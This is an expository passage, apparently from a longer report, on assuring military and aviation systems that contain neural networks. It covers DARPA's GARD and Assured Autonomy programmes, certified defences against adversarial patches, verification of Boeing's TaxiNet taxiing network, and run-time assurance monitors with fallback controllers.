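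By March 2024 DARPA had passed some of the tools to CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. Turek said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against digital noise and physical patches, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon had requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, as the work was ending. A copy of Armory's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a software index, refers new users to a successor that Two Six Technologies maintains. Draper hoped that developers who shared a toolbox could install each new defence quickly, much as they install security updates, but he did not expect GARD to end the contest with attackers.

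### A defence with a proof

Stronger attacks kept defeating existing defences, so researchers looked for ones with a mathematical guarantee, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) recounts. Randomised smoothing, one of the best known, works with almost any image classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer.

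The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change to the image smaller than the radius R can alter the result:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

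The formula works because an attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap and most votes stay the same. In the worst case, the leader's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, both reach one half when ‖δ‖ is 0.64, so the guarantee covers only smaller changes. More noise does not always widen the radius, because it also makes the image harder to recognise. If doubling σ to 1 reduced pA to 0.7 and raised pB to 0.3, R would shrink to 0.52.

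The certificate holds against every attack within the radius, including ones that nobody has invented, so an adaptive attacker gains nothing. But each certificate covers only one image, and it guarantees only that the classifier's answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong, as when it mistakes the truck for a bus.

The software also has to estimate pA from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, it can be 99.9 percent confident only that pA is at least 0.993, which limits R to about 1.23 when σ is 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to about 1.9. Even at 1,000 copies per frame, a camera that takes 10 frames a second would require running the network 10,000 times a second.

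A radius of 0.64 is tiny compared with ordinary changes in a physical scene. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in the image, it allows each to change by 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Brightening the whole picture by 0.01, as a thinning cloud might, moves the image a distance of 3.9. Turning a single pixel from black to white moves it 1.7, and a patch 50 pixels square that alters each value by 0.5 moves it 43, or 68 times the radius. The classifier may well handle all of these changes correctly, but the certificate covers none of them. The formula measures the distance between two lists of numbers, which has little to do with how hard the change is to make physically.

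GARD funded some of the research on certificates. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) names the programme in its acknowledgements, and *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) lists GARD's funding number. The second paper's method is better suited to defending against a physical attacker. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), the method classifies many small regions of the image separately and takes a majority vote.

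A patch can corrupt only the votes of the regions it touches. Suppose the software cuts a 224-pixel-wide image into overlapping vertical bands, each 20 pixels wide, one starting at every column and wrapping around at the edge. A patch 30 pixels wide touches 49 of the 224 bands. In the worst case, all 49 votes move from the leader to the runner-up and reduce the lead by 98, so any larger lead guarantees the result, whatever is printed on the patch. If the drone halves its distance to the truck, the patch becomes 60 pixels wide and touches 79 bands, and the lead must exceed 158. The guarantee therefore depends on how close the planner flies the drone, which the classifier's designers do not control.

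### Printed patches in 2025 and 2026

Undefended detectors remain easy to fool. *ARMOR* (2026) tested detectors for aerial images on cars with printed patches fixed to their roofs. The patches cut an undefended detector's average confidence that it saw the car from 0.83 to 0.01. Under the same attack, average confidence was 0.38 with a comparison defence and 0.75 with the new defence, also called ARMOR. With motion blur, the new defence kept confidence at 0.59 under attack, but its confidence on blurred footage with no patch was only 0.65, against 0.92 for the undefended detector. A drone that often encounters blur but rarely encounters patches might therefore perform better without the defence.

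The attackers had not designed those roof patches against ARMOR. The researchers also used an existing design for the patches they placed around a car, because designing one to counter the defence would have taken over 600 times the resources needed to do so for a patch on the car. That is some protection against an attacker with few resources, but an army might be willing to commit them, and the results with these patches don't show how well ARMOR would hold up against patches designed to defeat it.

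Keeping a model secret protects it less than a buyer might hope. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes patches that lower the accuracy of several detectors on more than one set of images. In digital tests, they were more effective than three earlier kinds of patch. The researchers targeted trucks in their simulated driving tests because a flat patch fits easily on a truck.

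### When the detector is wrong and the system is not

A mission can still succeed when the detector is fooled, because the drone has a tracker that stores the truck's last known position, it could carry a second kind of sensor, and an operator is watching. As early as 2019, *Talk Proposal* asked whether adversarial examples threatened real systems at all and noted that two existing defences ignored the system as a whole. In 2020, a group from Army laboratories, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center wrote in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse et al.) that research on defences concentrated mainly on the model itself.

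Armory's tests include a second sensor that measures distance. The scores below are for detectors without a defence:

| View | Sensors | No attack | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street level | Camera | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Street level | Camera and depth | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Overhead | Camera | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Overhead | Camera and depth | 0.66 | 0.14 |

At street level, the depth sensor improved the detector's performance before the attack, but the patch lowered its score by about 0.4 points with or without the sensor. The attack on the combined system also altered the depth readings by up to 3 metres. Such an attack makes the second sensor less useful, much as fog makes the drone's second camera less useful.

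Tracking objects over time did not protect the system either. Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* scores the detection of vehicles and the linking of detections between frames separately. Under attack, the linking score fell only from 0.62 to 0.57, but the detection score fell from 0.49 to 0.18, which lowered the combined score from 0.55 to 0.32. The tracker could still link the boxes it received, but far fewer of them were good. Adding JPEG compression as a defence lowered the combined score against a weaker patch from 0.48 to 0.34. Even with no attack, the defended tracker scored only 0.42. In Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*, where the task was to follow a single object, as the drone must, the attack reduced the overlap between the tracker's box and the real object from 0.55 to 0.14.

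Other parts of a system can override a fooled model. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator. They designed patches using full knowledge of each program's vision model, but not its other sensors, control software or rules. Patches meant to stop the car still worked on all three programs.

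Patches meant to steer the car off course fooled the models of two programs, TCP and NEAT, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Both programs compare the model's planned path with the next point on a satellite-navigation route and steer towards the route if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched off these rules in TCP, the same attack drove the car out of its lane. The attack failed against NEAT even without the rules, probably because of the controller that turns a planned path into steering commands. The researchers calculated that TCP's navigation rules alone made steering attacks impossible in at least 30 percent of locations in the simulated town.

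The difference between stopping and steering probably arises because the rules compare the car's direction with the route, and an unnecessary stop does not take the car off the route. Earlier research found that such rules can also cause errors in ordinary driving. The results come from only two stretches of road, and Wong and colleagues optimised their patches against the vision models alone, so the rules have not yet faced a properly adaptive attack. An attacker who knew the rules could try to stay within the deviation they allow. The researchers propose including attackers' knowledge of the rules in future threat models.

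The convoy drone would probably show the same split. A rule based on satellite navigation can keep it out of the no-fly zone however badly a patch fools the detector, so the safety part of its assurance case might survive. But the planner's rules can't determine which truck the drone should follow.

A system can also respond to doubt by looking again. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) describes a defence that changes its viewpoint to gather more evidence, and reports tests on 41 simulated vehicles. The third phase of GARD had called for defences of this type. For the drone, a second look means a different flight path, so the planner has to be part of the defence and must still avoid the no-fly zone. *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (2022) tested planner-level protections using altered stop signs, and found that simulation approximated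 tests on a real vehicle reasonably well.

Wong and colleagues assumed that nobody was watching the road, so they did not limit how conspicuous their patches could be. An operator watching the drone's video might spot a garish square on a truck's roof at once. But if the screen shows only the vehicles the detector has found, a patch that hides the truck from the detector also hides it from the operator.

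## Assuring a vehicle that contains learned parts: the Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA had already funded proofs about vehicle software, but people had written that software line by line. In the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, researchers rebuilt key software for a quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter, and proved mathematically that critical parts of it met their specifications. A red team, a group that attacks a system for its owner to find weaknesses, started inside one part of the helicopter's computer and could not reach the flight controls from there.

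A neural network has no comparable specification. Nobody writes down what the convoy drone's detector should do with every possible picture, and an engineer who could do so would have little need to train it. DARPA presented the Assured Autonomy programme to bidders in 2017 and planned to start it in 2018. Its aim was to assure whole vehicles that contain learned parts.

### Assurance that continues in operation

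DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes the programme's aim as "continual assurance". Developers provisionally assure the vehicle's safety and correct function at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that assurance in operation as the vehicle and its surroundings change. Existing safety standards assumed that a system stops learning once it enters service.

In *Assured Autonomy*, the programme's manager, Sandeep Neema (2017), contrasted brakes that a driver applies through a computer with brakes that a learned vision system applies to avoid a collision. Engineers could assure the safety of the driver's brakes, but not the automated ones. Neema proposed to treat tests and proofs of learned parts as "conditional evidence", and to have monitors check the conditions while the vehicle runs. For the convoy drone, a good test result in daylight would support the assurance case only while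 a monitor found that the pictures still resembled daylight.

Neema's slides included targets, which he offered as illustrations for bidders to adapt:

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned components in the system | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Numbers needed to describe the system's state | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Computing overhead of the monitors | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Physical trials, as a share of current practice | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |

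The first row's measure, the number of learned components working together in one vehicle, is unusual among the programmes described so far. The target in the last row is very ambitious. Neema put current practice at 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials, so the final target was 10 to 100. That is well short of the 300 or so failure-free flights needed to show that the convoy drone fails less than 1 percent of the time, so proofs and simulations would have to supply the rest of the evidence.

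### Tests in the air, on land and under water

DARPA assigned some teams to develop assurance methods and others to supply vehicles to try them on. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the results of the first 18-month phase.

Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an uncrewed submarine that had to inspect a seabed structure without a map of the area. DARPA reported that the learned component significantly reduced the mission's time and energy use, but published no figures. HRL Laboratories and an Army vehicle centre used a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle whose software sorted laser measurements into ground and obstacles. The team combined computer-checked proofs with a monitor that measured how far the vehicle departed from the mathematical model used in the proofs.

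For the air problem, Boeing supplied a flight simulator and a small test aircraft that had to taxi on an airfield. Boeing worked with the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT, a contractor whose researchers worked at a NASA site. In the live exercise, the aircraft steered around an obstacle and stopped when the researchers obscured its camera. Neema said the technology still needed important work before real deployment.

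Other teams worked on methods with wider uses. Galois' *Assured Learning* describes a plan, shared with four universities, to train provably correct networks and generate tests for the complete control loop. SRI received $2.02 million, according to its *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*, and developed TrinityAI, software to make models more resistant to attack and easier to interpret.

### Splitting the claim about a taxiing aircraft

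The taxiing problem produced the most detailed public research. Boeing's experimental system, TaxiNet, uses a camera on the aircraft's right wing. A neural network takes each picture and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres (the cross-track error, *p*) and the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline (the heading error, θ). A handwritten controller turns these into a steering angle. The aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture from the new position.

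Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*). Other researchers used looser limits, such as the edge of the taxiway.

Collins Aerospace and its partners, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, based their approach on assume-guarantee contracts. Such a contract states what a component promises to do, provided that its inputs meet stated conditions. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a model of the taxiing system's architecture and a tool called AGREE that checks its contracts. A simplified set for taxiing might be:

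| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and network | The aircraft is on a suitable runway, in suitable light and weather | Estimates of *p* and θ are within fixed limits of the truth |
| Controller | The estimates are within those limits | The steering angle follows the control law |
| Aircraft | It starts near the centreline and receives that steering angle | It stays within 1.5 metres of the centreline |

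Each guarantee supplies the next part's assumption, so the three contracts together imply Boeing's requirement. Different engineers can then establish each contract by whatever method suits it. The proof moves forward in time to avoid circular reasoning, since the network's guarantee assumes the aircraft is on the runway and the aircraft depends on the network to stay there. If the aircraft starts on the runway, the contracts keep it there for one step, which satisfies the network's assumption for the next picture.

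The limits on the estimates follow from the control law. The version in Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, is:

φ = −0.74*p* − 0.44θ

Here φ is the steering angle, with angles in degrees. Suppose the network always overestimates *p* by *a* metres and θ by *b* degrees. The aircraft settles on a straight path parallel to the centreline when θ and φ are both zero, which requires 0.74(*p* + *a*) + 0.44*b* = 0, or:

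*p* = −(*a* + 0.59*b*)

Constant errors of half a metre and one degree leave the aircraft 1.1 metres from the centreline, which is acceptable, but constant errors of one metre and one degree leave it 1.6 metres away, which breaks the requirement. A contract for the network therefore has to limit both errors together, and the proof has to cover errors that change from one picture to the next.

At least one version of the network could not have met such limits. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports average errors of 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees on 11,108 images supplied by an industry partner. If errors of that size persisted in the same unfavourable direction, the control law above would hold the aircraft 5.9 metres from the centreline.

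### What a network verifier proves

A neural-network verifier is software that proves statements about every input in a range, which no number of tests can do. The user specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier either proves that no input in the set produces a forbidden output, or finds one that does.

Many networks consist of weighted sums and an operation called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a tiny network might compute *y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1) for inputs between 0 and 2. A quick estimate treats the two terms separately. The first is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so *y* is at most 2. A verifier can find a tighter bound by splitting the range at 1. Up to 1, the second term is zero, so *y* equals *x* and is at most 1. Above 1, *y* equals *x* − (*x* − 1), which is 1. This proves that *y* never exceeds 1 for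 any of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

Every ReLU can double the number of cases a verifier must cover, so 32 of them allow about 4.3 billion combinations. A good verifier rules out most of these in groups, but the difficulty still grows quickly. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that the computation required by Reluplex, an early verifier, rises exponentially with the size of the network.

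Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore built a much smaller taxiing network at Stanford, partly with DARPA money. Whereas Boeing's network takes a colour picture of 216,000 numbers, they reduced each picture to a grey grid of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers, and trained a network with only 32 ReLUs. It performed well in 400 random simulations. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline, and never more than 1.02 metres.

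A verifier called Marabou could then calculate, for example, how far the steering command for a given picture can move if no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Like the certificates for randomised smoothing, the result covers every small change to one image. But a taxiing aircraft's camera takes a long sequence of images, and a small steering error affects the ones that follow. Julian and colleagues used Marabou to find the most damaging change to each picture, and a search program to choose whether to push the aircraft left or right at each step.

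Changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 7 on the usual scale of 0 to 255) was enough to drive the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. With a limit of 0.027, the search found no failure, though this does not prove that none exists. Constantly pushing the aircraft in one direction was not enough, even at 0.035. The successful attack first turned the aircraft right, then swung it sharply left across the centreline, in the gap between two painted dashes. The aircraft stayed on the taxiway when the crossing did not fall in a gap. The researchers also tried 5,000 random changes at each step and used the worst, but the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres.

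### Pictures that nobody can define

Marabou can prove a statement about the neighbourhood of one picture because the user can define that neighbourhood exactly. The contract for the network must cover a much larger set of pictures, namely every one the camera might take when the aircraft is at a given position and heading. Katz and colleagues point out that engineers would have to define "all images in pixel space that look like a runway".

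The contract would be false if it covered every possible picture. Even the tiny grey grid, with 256 brightness levels, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions, and nearly all of them look like static, from which no network could read the aircraft's position. Restricting the contract to runway pictures requires a formal rule for recognising them in rain, in shadow and with worn paint, but developers train networks because they do not have such a rule. Some pictures may also have no correct reading, because two different positions can produce the same image if snow hides all the markings.

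Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce images like those in its training set. Their GAN generates an image of the runway for a given position and heading, and two other inputs vary details such as how much of a painted dash is visible. They connected its output to the taxiing network, so the combined network takes four numbers instead of 128, and the range of each is easy to specify.

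They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated picture could cause. The next position and heading then came from the equations of motion:

*p* ← *p* + *v*Δ*t* sin θ

θ ← θ + (*v*/*L*)Δ*t* tan φ

Here *v* is the speed, 5 metres per second, *L* is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 metres, and Δ*t* is the time step. The researchers used whole ranges of angles, so the calculation included every cell the aircraft could reach and some it could not. A cell was therefore certainly safe if none of the calculated paths from it left the runway.

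The proof covered starting points across the whole runway, as long as the aircraft was pointing reasonably straight. It was inconclusive near the edges when the aircraft pointed outwards, probably because the aircraft had no room left to turn. From any starting heading within 10 degrees of straight, the aircraft reached the area near the centreline within 16 seconds and stayed there.

This proof covers the network, the controller and the aircraft's motion together, but only for pictures the GAN can generate. NASA and the National Science Foundation funded the work, not DARPA. The GAN was trained on 10,000 simulated pictures of one 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues narrowed the range of its two extra inputs because extreme values produced distorted images. They also measured how closely the GAN could reproduce each training picture. This check is useful, but it cannot reveal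 conditions missing from the training set. Julian and colleagues had earlier caused the same kind of small network to steer the aircraft off the taxiway by making faint changes to its input pictures. The two results are compatible because the GAN does not generate those changes.

### Failures caused by shadows and crossings

The requirement for the whole aircraft, unlike the one for its network, is easy to write formally: *p* must stay within 1.5 metres. Testers can check it in a simulator without defining a runway picture. Fremont and colleagues did this with VerifAI, a toolkit developed at Berkeley, and X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position and heading. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which pictures it had used for training, so the researchers could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training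 data.

Each test lasted 30 seconds. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, so it had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of it and then had to stay there. It succeeded in 55.2 percent of about 4,000 runs and left the runway completely in 9.1 percent.

The aircraft followed the centreline poorly in dim early-morning light and veered off where another runway crossed its own and interrupted the markings. It also performed erratically on sunny afternoons. The aircraft's own shadow entered the picture after noon, and when the researchers repeated the tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. Every failed run succeeded when they gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, which showed that errors in the network's estimates had caused all the failures they had found.

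Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions on more varied pictures:

| Version of the network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Varied conditions, chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Varied conditions, spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra pictures of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better at the crossing but worse on the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the researchers continued training the 82 percent version with added pictures of the crossing, and its success rate fell to 73 percent. Fixing one weakness can therefore worsen performance elsewhere. Fremont and colleagues considered a 14 percent failure rate clearly unacceptable for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

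A GAN-based proof can miss failures like these. A GAN trained on one stretch of runway generates images of that stretch, so the proof does not cover a crossing further along.

Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced both the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each error, so they did not need to draw pictures. For example, when the aircraft was pointing roughly straight, the network recognised this in 67.5 percent of the test pictures and reported a turn to one particular side in 30.4 percent. A program called PRISM can combine these frequencies with a model of the controller and the aircraft to calculate the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway. The method works for a network of any size, and the researchers can add confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of test pictures.

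The calculation assumes that the test pictures represent the conditions in use and that those conditions stay the same. It also assumes that errors are independent from one reading to the next. If they are, a 30.4 percent chance of error on each reading gives about a 0.26 percent chance of five errors in a row. If a shadow causes the error and stays in view, the chance of five in a row could be close to 30 percent. Consecutive errors push an aircraft off course, so assuming independence could greatly understate the danger.

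Another approach starts from the rest of the system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) allows the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, then derives the conditions they must meet for the aircraft to stay safe. Engineers can write these conditions down because they concern sequences of positions and headings instead of pixels, but someone must still find evidence that the network meets them.

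### Assurance cases that do not rely on the network

Collins Aerospace built its assurance case with a tool called Resolute, which links the argument to the model of the system's architecture. According to Cofer, the argument relied on several monitors that estimate the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, motion sensors and conventional image processing, and on software that slows or stops the aircraft when it drifts too far. It did not need to claim that the network reads every picture correctly. The team used formal specifications to generate the software that chooses between monitors, along with a proof that this software is correct.

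To test the arrangement, the team deliberately used a poorly trained network that had learned only from morning pictures, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. With this approach, engineers must verify the monitors instead of the network, and Cofer asked whether they could always build monitors that are easier to verify. The monitor that detects the painted line might also work poorly in the same fog or shadow as the network, which is one reason to include satellite navigation.

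A written assurance case describes the aircraft before it moves. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) developed a way to update, as the aircraft taxied, the probability that it was truly within 2 metres of the centreline. A statistical model calculated this probability from the current image, the network's recent estimates and the way the aircraft normally moves. It also predicted the probability about two seconds ahead, roughly the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. If the probability of being outside the limit reached 30 percent, the claim no longer held, and the system could slow the aircraft down or stop it. The researchers set this threshold by engineering judgement, as a compromise between the risk of leaving the runway and stopping too often.

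The statistical model detected the most errors in the conditions where the network performed worst. When a network trained only in clear weather was tested under cloud at 12:15 pm, its own estimates revealed 1 percent of the occasions when the aircraft was more than 2 metres off. The statistical model detected 99 percent, but it also raised a false alarm on 20 percent of the occasions when the aircraft was within the limit. In clear weather at 11:45 am, the statistical model detected 80 percent, compared with 20 percent for the network alone.

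Asaadi and colleagues also note that an aircraft can leave the 2-metre band even when its network estimates the position accurately. A measure of the network's accuracy cannot detect this, so a measure that tracks the aircraft, like theirs, is needed. But their statistical model is also partly learned. It infers the aircraft's position using 280 decision trees, which were trained on pictures from the same collection of simulated conditions as the network. The researchers accept that the model and its software also need to be assured.

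### What outlasted the programme

Neema's schedule placed the final demonstration in spring 2022. On 9 May that year, *Assured Autonomy* (DOT&E, 2022), a page from the Pentagon's operational test office, still described the programme in the present tense. A year later, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) presented the company's work on ANSR, a DARPA programme that combines learning with logical rules.

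Later work in Assured Autonomy included collision avoidance. Cofer reported a demonstration in which one aircraft used a neural network to plan a path around another, with a conventional planner as a backup. The network received positions and speeds, so engineers could define a dangerous encounter exactly, which is much harder to do for a picture of a runway. That precision made the verifier, Marabou, useful. It confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another one flying dangerously close in the same direction. It also found an oncoming encounter, at the minimum distance, in which the aircraft did not turn away.

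DARPA's web page links developers to a public collection of the programme's tools, but mentions no vehicle in service that depends on them. Civil aviation has taken up some of the ideas. Collins worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on a 2023 report that proposed using formal methods to meet some certification objectives, and demonstrated these methods on software that estimates how long a part will last. Boeing has since demonstrated automated taxiing in a project with EASA, according to Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*.

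Cofer expected the first approvals to go to software whose failure would have little effect, or to simple networks with a few numerical inputs. He described perception as a strength of machine learning but also the hardest part to verify. Aviation authorities want evidence that safety-critical software does what its requirements state and nothing else. Part of that evidence is a record of how much of the code the tests have exercised. With a neural network, developers can easily exercise all of the code without learning anything about unintended behaviour.

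Research on the complete loop has continued. *SAVER* (2024) tested TaxiNet with random noise in its images, starting the aircraft 5 metres from the centreline. After 100 metres of taxiing, the aircraft could not get within 1 metre of the line with at least 90 percent likelihood. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) analyses taxiing separately for each scenario, such as bright or dark conditions. This makes the network's errors easier to describe, but somebody has to list the scenarios and recognise which one the aircraft is in. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) observes that the standard verification methods still treat networks in isolation, and distinguishes them from research on complete control systems.

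The most direct successor to the GAN proof is *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), from Stanford. It describes the verification of vision-based control as "largely open" and replaces the GAN with a model whose extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting. This makes it possible to identify which conditions a proof over a range of those inputs covers, which was not possible with the GAN's abstract inputs. The new model also reproduced unseen images more accurately than the GANs for both taxiing and emergency braking, with up to 130 times fewer parameters.

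Akinwande and colleagues ran their verification procedure only on emergency braking. In a greyscale version of the problem, an earlier verifier had left 38 percent of the starting conditions undecided, and the new procedure decided all of them. In colour, where nobody had reported a result before, it decided more than 80 percent. "Decided" includes regions where the procedure found a failure, so these figures are not the share of conditions in which the vehicle is safe. The procedure lets the lighting change freely from one step to the next. This can make a safe system harder to prove safe, but the proof still covers a shadow that stays in view, provided the model can generate it. The model learned from simulated pictures, and the researchers state that the guarantee applies to a real vehicle only as far as the model matches that vehicle's camera and surroundings.

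## Limiting a learned pilot at run time: Air Force laboratory work and the ACE flights

The monitors on Collins Aerospace's taxiing aircraft could overrule the network and bring the aircraft to a stop. A jet in flight cannot stop, so it needs another safe fallback. Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) work on this problem through run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks a system in operation and switches to a trusted backup when the system is about to break a safety limit.

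### An untrusted pilot and a trusted backup

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a design with four main parts. A primary controller, which may be a neural network, complicated conventional software or a human pilot, flies the aircraft, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. A monitor calculates whether the aircraft could still escape danger after carrying out the primary controller's next command. A backup controller, often a fixed escape manoeuvre, is available to take over. A switching rule passes on the primary controller's command if it passes the monitor's check, and otherwise substitutes the backup's.

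Engineers can verify the monitor, the backup and the switch without knowing how the primary controller works. This verification gets no harder if developers replace a small neural network with a huge one, and engineers need not repeat it each time developers retrain the network. Retraining the convoy drone's detector made the results of 300 test flights obsolete, but a proof about the drone's monitor and backup could remain valid. Hobbs and colleagues still want some evidence that the primary controller is safe. A controller that keeps triggering the backup is also unlikely to finish its mission.

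The monitor needs a precise definition of safety, and the absence of a crash so far is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. A state is safe only if the backup can keep the vehicle out of danger from that point on. Engineers express this with a function h of the vehicle's state x, which includes its position and speed:

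h(x) ≥ 0

When h is positive, the vehicle still has room to spare. At zero the backup must act at once, and below zero it is too late. The backup must also keep the margin from shrinking any further when it reaches zero:

dh/dt ≥ 0 whenever h(x) = 0

A vehicle that starts with h at zero or above then stays in the safe region, provided that the equations describe it correctly.

### Braking before a wall

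Suppose a car is approaching a wall at distance d and speed v, and its brakes can slow it at a rate a. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), so its margin is:

h = d − v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 30 m/s towards a wall 100 metres away, with brakes that slow it at 6 m/s², needs 75 metres to stop and has 25 to spare. At 36 m/s it needs 108 metres, so it would have had to start braking at least 8 metres earlier to avoid the wall.

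| Speed | Margin with braking at 6 m/s² | Margin on a slippery road, braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 66.7 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 25 m | −12.5 m |
| 34.6 m/s | 0 m | −50 m |
| 36 m/s | −8 m | −62 m |

If the monitor checks ten times a second and the primary controller holds the car at 30 m/s, the margin shrinks by 3 metres between checks. After 0.8 seconds the margin is 1 metre. Another tenth of a second at that speed would take it to −2 metres, so the monitor rejects the command and applies the brakes, and the car stops 1 metre from the wall.

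A switch like this brakes late and hard. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a gentler method, active set invariance filtering, which changes the primary controller's command as little as possible while limiting how quickly the margin can shrink. If u is the car's acceleration, with braking as a negative number, the margin changes at the rate dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a). The designer might require dh/dt ≥ −γh, where a smaller γ makes the filter more cautious. For the car, this gives:

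u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

With γ set to 1 per second, a car at 30 m/s with 25 metres to spare must already brake at no less than 1 m/s². The required braking rises to the full 6 m/s² as the margin falls to zero. The ride is smoother than with a switch, but the method generally needs more computing power.

Both methods depend on knowing d. If the sensor reads 100 metres when the wall is 70 metres away, the monitor calculates a margin of 25 metres at 30 m/s. The true margin is −5 metres, so the car will crash even if it brakes immediately.

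Engineers can allow for errors if they know how large the errors can be. Suppose the distance reading may be up to 10 metres too long and the brakes may slow the car by only 4 m/s². If the monitor assumes the worst of both, the highest safe speed at a reading of 100 metres falls from 34.6 to 26.8 m/s. The car is safe despite these errors, but in good conditions it drives more slowly than it needs to.

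Such a limit is harder to set when a camera and a neural network supply d. The engineers no longer need to verify the network that drives the car, but they need a limit on the error of the network that measures distance. A test showing that 95 percent of its readings are within 10 metres of the true distance is not enough, because the car could crash on one of the other 5 percent. If the network misses the wall, the monitor may receive the distance to something behind the wall and calculate a large safety margin.

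The convoy drone's no-fly-zone rule avoids this problem because the rule relies on satellite navigation. If the drone has fixed wings, its backup could be a turn into a safe holding circle. When the drone is flying straight at the boundary and can turn within a radius of 60 metres, its margin is roughly d − 60 metres, where d is its distance from the boundary. Using a camera to keep the drone clear of other aircraft would make the safety argument depend on the learned sensor again.

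### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Air Force already uses run-time assurance to protect human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Software then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes the student's later meeting with the squadron that had tested the software.

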